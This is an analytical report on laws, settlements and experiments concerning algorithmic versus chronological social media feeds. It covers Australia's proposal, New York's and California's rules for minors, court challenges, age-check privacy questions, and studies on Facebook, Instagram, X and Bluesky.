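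The Greens and Chanel Contos, who campaigns against sexual violence through the group Teach Us Consent, wanted platforms to obtain explicit consent before showing algorithmic content (Wilkes, 2026, *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*). In an open letter to Albanese in late 2025, Teach Us Consent argued that ranked feeds reward posts that provoke outrage, fear and arousal, and that they push misogynistic material to boys and young men. The group also suggested that some people might simply want help spending less time on social media. Two former prime ministers, Malcolm Turnbull and Julia Gillard, supported the campaign (SBS, *Should adults opt in to switch off their social media algorithm*).

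The evidence around the campaign supports part of this argument. SBS cites a 2024 Dublin City University study in which researchers set up YouTube and TikTok accounts that appeared to belong to men. The apps almost immediately recommended "masculinist", anti-feminist or other extremist content, even to accounts that hadn't searched for it. This is a good reason not to treat the ranked feed as a neutral starting point, but it doesn't show how much of this material ordinary users see or whether it changes their behaviour. Teach Us Consent also pointed to a 10% rise in reported sexual assaults in Australia in a year, but reports could rise for many reasons, and the figure doesn't link the rise to feeds. An opt-in rule would also do little about a young man who already follows misogynistic creators, since their posts would stay in his following feed.

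The argument about defaults doesn't depend on those claims. Mirza, Giardini and Buza (2025), in *How Can Governments Regulate Default Settings to Unlock User-Friendly Features?*, point out that platforms leave many useful protections off by default and users may not know they exist. Dali Kaafar, a cybersecurity researcher at Macquarie University, told Wilkes that an opt-out is "the weakest version of a good idea". He objects that most people will never find the switch, and that the platform will continue to profile those who do. A notification partly answers the first objection, because nobody would have to hunt for the control. The second still stands, because choosing a following feed changes what the app displays but doesn't stop it from recording what the user watches.

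Repeated prompts are a particular risk under opt-in, because a company that needs consent to show its most engaging feed has a strong reason to keep asking. Most of the 400 people in the example could end up back on the ranked feed without thinking about it. An opt-in rule would need something like Europe's provision on repeated pop-ups to prevent this.

The Greens had the votes to press for an opt-in default in November. According to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), they won a right for individuals to sue platforms, along with the higher fines and penalties for companies that fail to protect users from addictive algorithms. Neither Information Age nor The Queenslander reported an opt-in default among the concessions.

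The conservative opposition accepted that children need protection online but argued that the draft gave politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech and left too much to the communications minister (Henderson, Taylor and Canavan, 2026, *Coalition opposes Labor's Digital Duty of Care bill in its current form*). Pauline Hanson, who leads the right-wing party One Nation, also opposed the bill, calling it censorship. Albanese answered that the plan was about "giving people control themselves, over what they see", Information Age reported.

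Albanese has the stronger argument about whether the feed choice restricts speech. A user who picks the following feed doesn't remove anyone's post from the platform, and can change back. The censorship charge fits the parts of the law that define harmful content better, and Wells dropped the proposed power to add new categories of harm before introducing the bill. The opposition's point about ministerial power is harder to dismiss for the feed choice, because the government's best-known online promise depends on rules that a minister will write later. Members of parliament could not debate the wording of those rules when they passed the bill.

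In an earlier statement quoted by Information Age, DIGI, which represents Meta, TikTok and Snapchat in Australia, said recommendation systems can help people find news and entertainment and connect shoppers with small businesses. Andrew McKellar, who heads the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, warned against damage to new businesses that rely on social media to build a customer base. A new bakery with 40 followers, for example, would not appear in the feeds of strangers who switched to seeing only accounts they follow. How much it lost would depend on how many people switched, and it could still reach them through search or advertising unless the rules covered those too. If recommendations were off unless users opted in, the bakery would be missing from more potential customers' feeds.

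Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, opposed aspects of the Australian rules in October, according to *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026). In a 2021 article on how Instagram works, he had defended ranking by saying that people were missing almost half of their close connections' posts before Instagram dropped the chronological feed. This is a serious objection to forcing everyone onto a newest-first feed, where busy pages can bury a friend's photograph, as they did in Maya's, but a weaker objection to letting people choose, because those who dislike missing posts can keep the ranked feed. It also supports ranking friends' posts more than it supports adding strangers' posts, which take up time people could spend on posts from friends. Australia could meet Mosseri's concern by accepting a following feed that puts close friends first, but if the app identified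 those friends from past behaviour, users still couldn't refuse profiling.

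## Laws and settlements that limit ranked feeds for minors

Under Australia's plan, people over 16 would be asked which feed they want. New York and California instead start minors on a feed without personalised recommendations, and in most cases a parent can allow a ranked feed. Both states restrict "addictive feeds", which they define as feeds that use data about the viewer to recommend or order other users' posts, with some listed exceptions. Technology companies are challenging both states in court, and the main deadlines fall in January 2027.

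### New York

New York passed the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in 2024. Attorney General Letitia James released the final rules at the end of July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. The Act covers platforms on which addictive feeds are a significant part of the service. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, addictive feeds count as significant if they account for at least 20% of the time that monthly active users spend on the platform over any six-month period.

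If people spend 50 minutes a day on a messaging app, including eight in its tab of recommended videos, the tab's share is 16% and the app is exempt. At ten minutes, the share is 20% and the law applies. One law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), describes the test as a share of interactions, which would help messaging apps. But Inside Privacy and another firm's account, ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), both describe it as a share of time.

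In New York, a covered platform can't show a user an addictive feed until it has established that the user is an adult or has a parent's consent. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects minors to get posts from accounts they follow, in a set order such as newest first. The law seems to allow more than that, because it defines an addictive feed as one that draws on information persistently tied to the user or device, or on the user's past interactions with posts. Ranking posts from followed accounts by the user's predicted reactions would therefore need consent. A feed of nationally popular posts uses neither kind of data, so TikTok could probably offer New York's teenagers something close to the non-personalized feed it offers in Europe.

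A parent can allow the addictive feed, and can also allow notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. The teenager has to start the process, and some will find involving a parent more off-putting than using a settings menu. The platform must first explain that the law requires a parent's consent, and it can contact the parent only if the teenager agrees. It must also tell the parent that the child can use the service without the feed. Parents have to pass an age check, and either parent or child can withdraw consent later.

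If a parent refuses the ranked feed, the company must still let the child use the platform. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation.

The rules let platforms choose among three kinds of age assurance, meaning methods of checking or estimating a user's age. Age estimation analyses a physical or behavioural characteristic, for example from a selfie or voice recording. Age inference uses information the company can verify, such as account activity or details linked to an email address or phone number. Age verification uses an identity document or official record. Platforms must offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification, and an accredited outside body must test and certify every method each year.

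The rules also limit how often an age-check method may mistake a minor for an adult. According to ZwillGen, the maximum is 1% for children aged 8 to 13 and 15% for 17-year-olds. The looser limit is sensible because software can't easily distinguish a 17-year-old's face from an 18-year-old's, and a stricter limit would shut out many young adults. However, the default will miss more of the oldest teenagers as a result.

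An adult in New York who refuses every age check, and whose age the platform can't infer, will get the same feed as a 12-year-old.

### California's two laws

California has one law for everyone under 18 and a stricter one for those under 16. The under-18 law, SB 976, dates from September 2024 and takes effect in stages. In the first stage, a company needs a parent's consent to show a ranked feed only if it actually knows the user is a minor, so a child who signed up with an adult's age keeps the ranked feed. Litigation delayed this stage until a federal appeals court let most of the law go ahead in September 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025).

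From 1 January 2027, the second stage requires a company that doesn't know a user's age to reasonably determine that the user is not a minor before showing an addictive feed without parental consent, according to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026). The state published proposed rules for these checks in May. According to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), the rules are still under review, and another state office will have 30 working days to examine them once they are submitted. If the department submitted them in early December, that examination could run past the 1 January start date.

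SB 976 also gives parents two controls over the feed. One limits a child's time on an addictive feed, by default to one hour a day. The other lets a parent set a default feed that isn't ranked using any of the child's data except age. A parent who has agreed to recommendations could therefore still have a following feed open first.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, AB 1709, on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). The law bans addictive feeds and autoplay for users under 16, and parents can't override the ban. Companies face penalties of up to $50,000 per affected minor for knowing violations, or $25,000 for negligent ones.

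The enacted text of AB 1709, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), bans only addictive feeds and autoplay by name, although the attorney general can add other features by regulation. Some accounts make the law sound broader. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) includes endless scrolling among the banned features, but the law mentions infinite scroll in its findings, not in the ban. The findings also mention a minimum age for social media, but the law lets under-16s keep an account if the platform gives them no addictive feature.

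But AB 1709 doesn't make companies offer such an account. They can delete under-16s' accounts instead, which New York forbids. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto the bill because it defined addictive features so broadly that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media, CalMatters reported. How close the law comes to a ban will depend partly on what companies are willing to build. Instagram already has a following feed, but a short-video app has more to lose from switching to one, as Maya's example showed, and so has more reason to close the accounts. It could also offer a feed of popular videos that each wait for a tap, which appears to satisfy the definition.

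### Nebraska and other states

Nebraska's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, passed in 2025, requires covered services to let users switch to a chronological feed, but the services can still show the ranked feed by default. A company can give everyone the same control, which avoids much of the trouble with age checks. However, the teenager or a parent has to make the switch, so the law's effect depends on whether they do.

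Several other states have passed laws that touch on feeds, though most of them limit something other than ranking.

| State and year passed | Rule that affects minors' feeds | Does it remove the ranked feed? |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont, 2025 | Limits the personal data that can select a minor's posts, mainly to explicit requests, settings and searches | Largely |
| Maryland, 2024 | Restricts profiling of children by default, with exceptions | In part |
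| Utah, 2024 | Turns off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications for minors; a federal judge blocked it in September 2024 | No |
| Virginia, 2025 | Limits under-16s to one hour a day on each app unless a parent changes the limit | No |
| Florida, 2024 | Bars under-14s from accounts on platforms with certain addictive features; 14- and 15-year-olds need a parent's consent | No |

Vermont's law is the closest to New York's. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube, has sued both states (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*).

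### Meta's settlement and Instagram's new option

On 26 August 2026, as a trial began, Meta settled a case in which states accused it of knowingly harming teenagers with addictive features. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some US territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). KALW and Hutchinson put the figure at $18 billion, but the lower figure is more exact and is stated as a maximum. Some of the money will go to children's mental health, and the states will decide how to spend the rest.

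Meta also agreed to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and stop sending them notifications during school hours, CalMatters reported. The agreed changes also include a feed without recommendations, which Instagram announced for December 2026 as part of the first group of measures. More measures are due in 2027. Americans aged 13 to 17 can set their home feed, Reels feed or both to show only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. A supervising parent can choose this setting for them but can't lock it.

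The choice lasts, unlike the old Following view. But it is still an opt-out, so nothing changes for a teenager unless someone in the family uses the setting. New York will require more of Instagram from 25 January unless a court intervenes, so the settlement will make the most difference in states without such a law.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. They advise platforms to choose posts for children based mainly on what the children say they want, and to give less weight to behaviour such as how long they watched a video. They also advise platforms to let children reset their recommendations, and to keep autoplay and push notifications off by default. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has met its legal duty to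 keep minors safe.

Under the European guidelines, a 14-year-old could keep a ranked feed based on topics she has picked. New York would probably allow something similar, since its definition exempts express and unambiguous requests for particular media. The guidelines advise companies to change their ranking, while New York uses a ban with exemptions.

In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a ban on engagement-based recommender systems for minors. Its resolution has no legal force, and a ban would need new legislation. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that could cover addictive design.

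The United Kingdom has focused on the content children see. Since July 2025 the online safety regulator, Ofcom, has required services whose recommendations put children at risk to filter harmful posts out of children's feeds. Services can still rank these feeds, which keep most of their ability to hold teenagers' attention. In January 2026 the government announced a consultation on a minimum age for social media and on limits to features such as endless scrolling.

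### Who has to act

The measures differ most in who has to do something before the ranked feed goes away, and in who can bring it back.

| Measure | Ages | Who must act to remove the ranked feed | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Under 18 | Nobody | A parent, after the teenager asks |
| California, SB 976 | Under 18 | Nobody, once the platform treats the user as a minor | A parent |
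| California, AB 1709 | Under 16 | Nobody | Nobody until the user turns 16 |
| Nebraska | Minors | The teenager or a parent | The person who controls the setting |
| Meta settlement | 13 to 17 | The teenager or a supervising parent | The teenager |
| EU, Article 38 | All ages | The user | The user |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Instagram users in New York, all aged 17, suppose the age check passes 150 as adults, the most the rules allow, and 250 of the others get a parent's consent to the ranked feed. The remaining 600 would stay on a feed of accounts they follow. Under the settlement alone, suppose 50 of the same 1,000 try the switch and 20 are still using it a month later, as in the first section's example. The settlement would then leave 20 people on much the same feed, compared with 600 under the law.

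Only the 15% error limit comes from the rules, and the result is sensitive to the other figures. If most teenagers asked for the ranked feed and most parents agreed, New York's default would protect far fewer teenagers. Many parents might agree to end an argument, or because their child's friends already had the ranked feed. AB 1709 removes that pressure, but it also takes the decision away from parents who have thought about it and see no harm.

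A ban with no parental override also raises a fairness problem, because a 15-year-old who uses recommendations to learn guitar loses them along with one who scrolls until 2 a.m. An override lets parents treat these cases differently, provided they know how their child uses the app.

### The free-speech objection

The companies' main constitutional argument is that choosing and ordering posts is speech, as it is when an editor lays out a newspaper. If so, the First Amendment would make these laws hard to defend. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated content moderation as expressive but left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are expressive too.

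The trade association NetChoice was the first to challenge SB 976, in November 2024. The courts blocked some parts of the law but not the feed restriction. The Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice couldn't argue for all the companies at once because some feeds might be more expressive than others. It did block a provision that let parents hide "like" counts, according to *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the group for which Iorio argued for design rules. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately and described their systems in detail.

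Those details counted against the companies when Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed restriction on 5 August 2026. PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* describes his order in detail. Davila divided each company's system into two steps. First, the company removes posts that break its rules. He considered this step expressive because people write those rules and make moral judgements in them. Then a model predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on or finish watching each remaining post. Davila found no message in this second step, and quoted a brief by EPIC and others saying that ranking systems are "designed to evaluate users, not messages".

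His distinction fits the core of X's formula, but it fits less well with the quality terms that Cunningham and colleagues found in many ranking systems. Ranking a careful news report above a rumour for its quality looks much like editing. A company that showed how much such terms shape its feed would have a stronger case than one that told the court it predicts what users will enjoy. Davila noted that his ruling was preliminary and that further facts could change the outcome.

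Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported that Davila later refused again to block the law. The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California filed its reply in early October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). California can enforce the feed restriction while the appeal is pending.

EFF bases its objection to SB 976 on teenagers' own speech rights. In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026), the group argues that the law keeps young people from tools that would show them other people's posts. Davila answered that the law removes nothing from the platforms and that minors can still search for anything. That is a good reply for teenagers who know what to look for, but it works less well for those who have never heard of the support group, hobby or political cause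 that a recommendation might have shown them. California's legislators partly acknowledged this problem in AB 1709 by setting up a commission to give nonbinding advice on subjects including safe online communities for isolated LGBTQ+ youth.

Google, Meta and TikTok filed three more suits on 4 November, this time against AB 1709. According to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026), Google stresses parents' right to choose, Meta its editorial discretion, and TikTok the need to redesign its product for younger users. EPIC replied the next day in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the suits mostly repeat arguments Davila rejected in August. That seems right for Meta's argument, since AB 1709 and SB 976 define an addictive feed in much the same way. Google's argument about parents is stronger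 than it was against SB 976, because AB 1709 gives parents no say.

The companies also rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Google argues that the law overrides California's limits on feeds and autoplay. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from the state's claims about the design of its apps. The ruling doesn't bind federal judges in California, but it supports treating an app's design separately from the posts on it.

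In New York, NetChoice filed its challenge on 23 November and asked a federal judge to stop enforcement before the rules take effect. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) reports the state's response that it is regulating how feeds and notifications keep children on a platform. Davila's order may help the state, but a New York court doesn't have to follow it.

### Age checks and privacy

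To apply a law only to minors, companies have to tell them apart from adults, so everyone may face an age check. NetChoice argues that all users will have to hand over sensitive information, which companies must then store, creating a target for hackers and a new way to track people. It adds that parents already have tools to manage what their children see. The privacy concern also leads to a speech objection, because some adults will give up a feed rather than upload a photo of their face or passport.

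New York's rules partly address this concern by requiring platforms to offer an age check and an appeal that need no identity document. Platforms can collect only the data they need, and must delete or de-identify it as soon as they have used it. Many adults may not have to do anything, since a company may already have enough information about a long-standing account to infer the owner's age. NetChoice therefore overstates the case when it suggests every user will have to supply something new.

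Inside Privacy notes that platforms must still keep a user's age status, the method used and the date of the decision for at least five years, where applicable. If Ana took a selfie to prove her age, the company would delete the picture but keep a record that she passed as an adult on a certain day. A thief could do much less with that record than with a copy of her passport. The protection depends on companies deleting the data as required, which users can't easily check.

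California tries to reduce the number of age checks. Under AB 1709, a platform first relies on an age bracket sent by the phone's operating system or app store, and uses SB 976's method only if that fails. One signal can serve many apps, so a user doesn't have to send a selfie to each of them. But if the phone has the wrong age, as when a child uses a parent's old handset, every app that relies on the signal will get the wrong age too. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supports the proposed SB 976 rules, which it says protect both privacy and speech. Its support carries some weight because privacy is its focus, though it also defends the law in court.

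Courts have not settled whether states can require age checks for ranked feeds. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to rule on the age checks in California's SB 976 because they had not taken effect and the state had not yet written the rules. That same year the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. California and New York can cite that decision, but it concerned material that states may keep from children, and most posts in a ranked feed are lawful for anyone to read.

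Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s offers some evidence of how age checks work at scale. It led platforms to close 4.7 million accounts held by about 2.5 million users, according to *AB 1709* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Platforms can evidently find many underage users when the law requires it, but the figures don't show how many they missed, or how many children opened new accounts with a false age or used someone else's account.

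New York's error limits leave a similar gap. Certification includes tests of how easily people can get round an age-check method, but those tests can't cover every situation at home. For example, the check may correctly judge an older brother's age, but he can then hand over his phone to a younger child. Children may try less hard to get round a feed rule than an account ban, because they can still message friends and see friends' posts. They also have less to hide from their parents, who could consent to the ranked feed under New York's law.

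## Experiments that moved people to a chronological feed

Researchers assign feeds at random because people who already use a following feed may differ from those who don't in age, habits or patience, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the feed's effect. They have run these experiments with real accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and Bluesky, keeping people on the assigned feed for between one week and three months. The experiments test whether people spend less time on the app and feel better after a switch.

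### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known of these experiments. Academics and Meta staff ran it from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with adult American users who had agreed to take part. They moved a randomly chosen group to a feed that showed the newest posts first and left the others on the ranked feed. Meta made the change, so participants didn't have to remember to select the feed.

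People on the chronological feed spent less time on both apps. Accounts of how much less vary wildly, because the researchers compared each group with the average American user and not directly with the other group. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more. If the average user spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook, those figures come to about 52 and 41 minutes. The difference is 11 minutes, or about a fifth:

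$$1-\frac{1.37}{1.73}\approx 0.21$$

The same calculation gives a fall of about 11% on Instagram. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users can shape themselves, rounds the two figures to 20% and 10%. Some press reports said time spent had halved, presumably because 37 is about half of 73, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* put the fall at 73%. Both are wrong because they count only the time above the average, not all the time people spent.

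The 73% figure also shows that the volunteers were unusually heavy users, which probably inflates the result. Their political activity on Facebook, such as reacting to political posts, fell by 0.21 standard deviations (SD). An SD measures how much people differ from one another, and researchers use it to compare effects recorded on different scales. They usually call an effect of 0.1 SD small. When the researchers weighted the results to resemble Facebook's American users as a whole, the fall shrank to 0.12 SD. A typical user's time on the app might likewise fall by less than a fifth.

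People spent some of the time they saved on other apps. Wired reported that Instagram users on the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube than those who kept the ranked feed, and Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* also names Reddit. These figures are less certain than those for Facebook and Instagram because Meta could log every minute on its own apps, while the researchers could track use of other apps only among people who agreed to it.

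The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how long people spent on each app to begin with. If participants averaged 45 minutes a day on Instagram and 15 on TikTok, the chronological feed would cut their Instagram use by five minutes and their TikTok use would rise by the same amount. If they averaged only five minutes on TikTok, their use of it would rise by less than two. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people move time to other apps, but it doesn't settle whether they spent less time on social apps overall. It also suggests a weakness in any requirement that covers only one company, since an American teenager who finds Instagram dull under Meta's settlement can open TikTok and get a ranked feed there.

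The chronological feed also changed which posts people saw. Out of every 1,000 posts on Facebook, the number from untrustworthy sources rose from about 26 to 44, and the number of political posts rose from 135 to 156. Uncivil posts fell from 32 to 18. People also saw more from politically moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by 22% and incivility didn't fall.

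### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Facebook's ranked feed differed from its normal version for much of the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking around the election, some to demote untrustworthy news. Using a separate set of Meta's data, they found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views. If the ranked feed showed less untrustworthy news than normal, the chronological feed would look worse by comparison.

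The chronological feed on Facebook had 69% more untrustworthy content than the ranked one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, the gap with an ordinary ranked feed would have been about 28% (1.69 × 0.76 = 1.28). The true correction is probably smaller, since the drop began on election day, almost halfway through the experiment. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

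According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, that their paper had acknowledged this, and that their conclusions stood. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that the team hadn't discussed the changes widely. Meta said it had been open about them. The changes were public by the week the paper came out, when Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* mentioned them.

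Bagchi and colleagues are right that the content results don't describe Facebook's normal feed. Their objection is a much smaller problem for the result on time, and may even strengthen it. They cite claims by Facebook employees that the company dropped the emergency measures to protect its growth. If that is true, the usual ranked feed was more engaging than the one in the experiment, and switching from it to a chronological feed would have reduced the time people spent on Facebook by more than a fifth.

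### Turning the ranked feed on and off at X

The Meta experiment moved people in only one direction. X offered both feeds as tabs in 2023, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could study switches in both directions without the company's help in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person normally used (about a quarter said the chronological one), and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and completing a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 people did so.

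Each row of the table compares people who changed feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Change of feed | Effect on engagement | Using X at least as much as before: changed feed | Using X at least as much as before: stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological to ranked | +0.14 SD | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Ranked to chronological | −0.06 SD, not significant | 78.9% | 80.5% |

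Engagement clearly rose when the ranked feed was turned on. Turning it off may have lowered engagement slightly, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 8% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.12 standard deviations to a rise of 0.01.

Neither change had a significant effect on wellbeing, which the researchers measured by asking about things like life satisfaction. Among adults who switched from X's ranked feed to its chronological one for seven weeks, the estimate pointed very slightly towards lower wellbeing. Its margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about 0.03 standard deviations, well below what researchers call a small effect. A longer change, or a change to an app that took up more of their day, might do more.

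Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of turning the ranked feed on and turning it off to the accounts people follow. A ranked feed shows users posts from strangers, and they follow some of them. When they later switch to a chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts. For example, if a user kept replying to a man who mocks cyclists and eventually followed him, his posts would appear in her chronological feed too.

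Among the 2,387 participants who shared lists of the accounts they followed, 11.7% of those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This also raised the share of posts from conservative accounts that their chronological feed would contain by nine percentage points. People who moved the other way did not follow noticeably different kinds of accounts afterwards. Political opinions also shifted by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction when the ranked feed was turned on, but did not shift back when it was turned off.

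The explanation accounts better for what people see than for how long they scroll. The two engagement effects, 0.14 and 0.06 SD, have wide margins of error, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The researchers also accept that people who had already picked the chronological feed may react differently to the same posts, perhaps because they care more about control.

If follows do carry over, a switch should change less for a long-standing user than a default would for a new one. An adult who opts out after ten years keeps a follow list shaped partly by the ranked feed. A 13-year-old who opens an account under New York's default has to build a list without recommended posts from strangers, except those that friends share. The resulting feed might be calmer, or just very short. The X experiment didn't test this, because its participants were already users.

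### Use and satisfaction in two smaller studies

People are poor judges of how much they scroll, so for *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 243 American X users to install a Chrome extension that recorded the posts they loaded. In the first week of the experiment, which ran in late 2023, the extension only recorded. In the second week it also locked each person into one of X's two feeds, chosen at random, and in the third week it switched them to the other.

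Participants loaded 709 more posts in the ranked week than in the chronological week, a big difference given that they averaged 1,306 in the ordinary week. They also liked, reposted or commented on about 20 more posts. However, the extension did not control the feed on their phones. Someone who found the chronological feed dull on a laptop could have opened the app instead, which would exaggerate the drop in use. The number of posts loaded also doesn't measure time spent, since people can scroll past ten weak posts in the time it takes to read one good one.

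In the ordinary week, two thirds of the posts these people loaded came from parts of X outside the two home feeds, such as individual profiles and the Explore page. A switch that covered only the home screen would not have affected most of the posts they loaded.

Wang and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction with X from one to five. The chronological week scored 3.23 and the ranked week 3.21, both significantly lower than the ordinary week's 3.38. In the ordinary week, 43% of participants saw posts from both feeds, so perhaps they liked being able to move between the two and resented losing the choice. That would favour an optional switch over a ban. But everyone had the ordinary week first, and three weeks of surveys might have made them less satisfied with X.

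The Bluesky experiment is unusual because the researchers wrote the ranked feed themselves. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and gave each user one of three feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the feeds: one ranked posts by predicted engagement to imitate X and Meta, one showed the newest posts first, and one also ranked posts but limited posts from the small number of extreme users who post the most.

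People on the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more or less than people on the chronological feed. But after the election they saw 57.3% more political posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), and they overestimated how hostile people in their network were to the other party. The chronological feed showed people less politics here but more on Facebook, so the effect of switching to one depends on the ranked feed it replaces.

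After the election, people on the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. Brady takes this to mean that platforms can cut divisive posts without boring their users. But the result compares two ways of ranking posts, so it doesn't show that people enjoy chronological order. If anything, it supports Narayanan's case for ranking feeds by goals other than engagement.

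### Why the effects differ in size

The results look as if they contradict one another, but the researchers were measuring quite different things.

| Experiment | Measure of use | Chronological feed compared with ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Time on the app | About 21% lower |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time on the app | About 11% lower |
| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Survey answers, for people who began on the ranked feed | 0.06 SD lower, not significant |
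| X, 2023 (Wang and colleagues) | Posts loaded in a browser in a week | 709 fewer |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Posting, liking and sharing | No significant difference |

An effect can sound much larger as a percentage than in SDs. If people average 50 minutes a day on an app, with an SD of 60 minutes because a few stay for hours, a 21% fall would be about ten minutes, or 0.18 SD. That is still three times the estimate from X, but the gap is smaller than "a fifth" and "not significant" suggest. The Bluesky measure is also the least likely to pick up a change in time spent, because someone can read for an hour without posting or liking anything.

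Participants switching away from their assigned feed probably explains little of why the effect on X was small compared with Facebook. The ranked feed was one tap away, and about 15% of participants said they hadn't kept to their assigned feed most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues based their main estimates on the feed they assigned, regardless of which one people used, which pulls the effect towards zero. But the estimates barely changed when they adjusted for this.

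The quality of the ranked feed probably explains more. Facebook's engineers had spent over a decade tuning theirs with records of what billions of people clicked on, while Brady's team built an imitation for one experiment. Time on an app should fall more when people leave a feed that is very good at holding attention than when they leave one that is only fairly good at it.

The feed that replaces the algorithmic one matters just as much. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* objects that the Meta result means little without knowing which posts the chronological feed could draw on, and that a feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently. This seems right, since untrustworthy content fell by 30.6% when another experiment from the same project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. A newest-first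 feed full of reshares and posts from busy pages is a poor test of one that shows friends' photographs and then stops. The Australian minister who decides what counts as a following feed could get a larger or smaller effect than Meta did, depending on the definition.

### From an assigned feed to a voluntary switch

None of these experiments tested what most of the laws offer, which is a switch that people can turn on and off themselves. Researchers assigned each volunteer a feed, so the results average over many people who would never have chosen the chronological one. Those who do choose it are likely to be different. In the X study, people who were already on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, used X somewhat more often, and were more likely to use it for news, so they don't seem to have been trying to cut down. A teenager who switches because she can't stop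 scrolling might benefit far more than the average volunteer, or she might return to the ranked feed the same day.

A chronological feed probably reduces time mainly by being less absorbing, which is also a reason to leave it. The people who find it dullest would reduce their time most if they had to keep it, but they are the first to go back when the switch is voluntary. The one-fifth fall on Facebook therefore likely overstates the effect among people who try the switch on their own. Payment could instead lead a study to understate the fall. The X participants had to stay on their assigned feed to be paid, which may have kept a few of them opening an app they would otherwise have dropped.

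Experiments on individuals also change the feed only for the participants. A participant's friends still had ranked feeds, and the creators she followed still tailored their posts to the ranking system. If New York moves most of its teenagers to following feeds at once, friends may post more because their posts now reach each other, or creators may post ten times a day to stay near the top. Companies would also adapt, perhaps by sending more notifications, which they have no reason to do for a trial with a few thousand volunteers.

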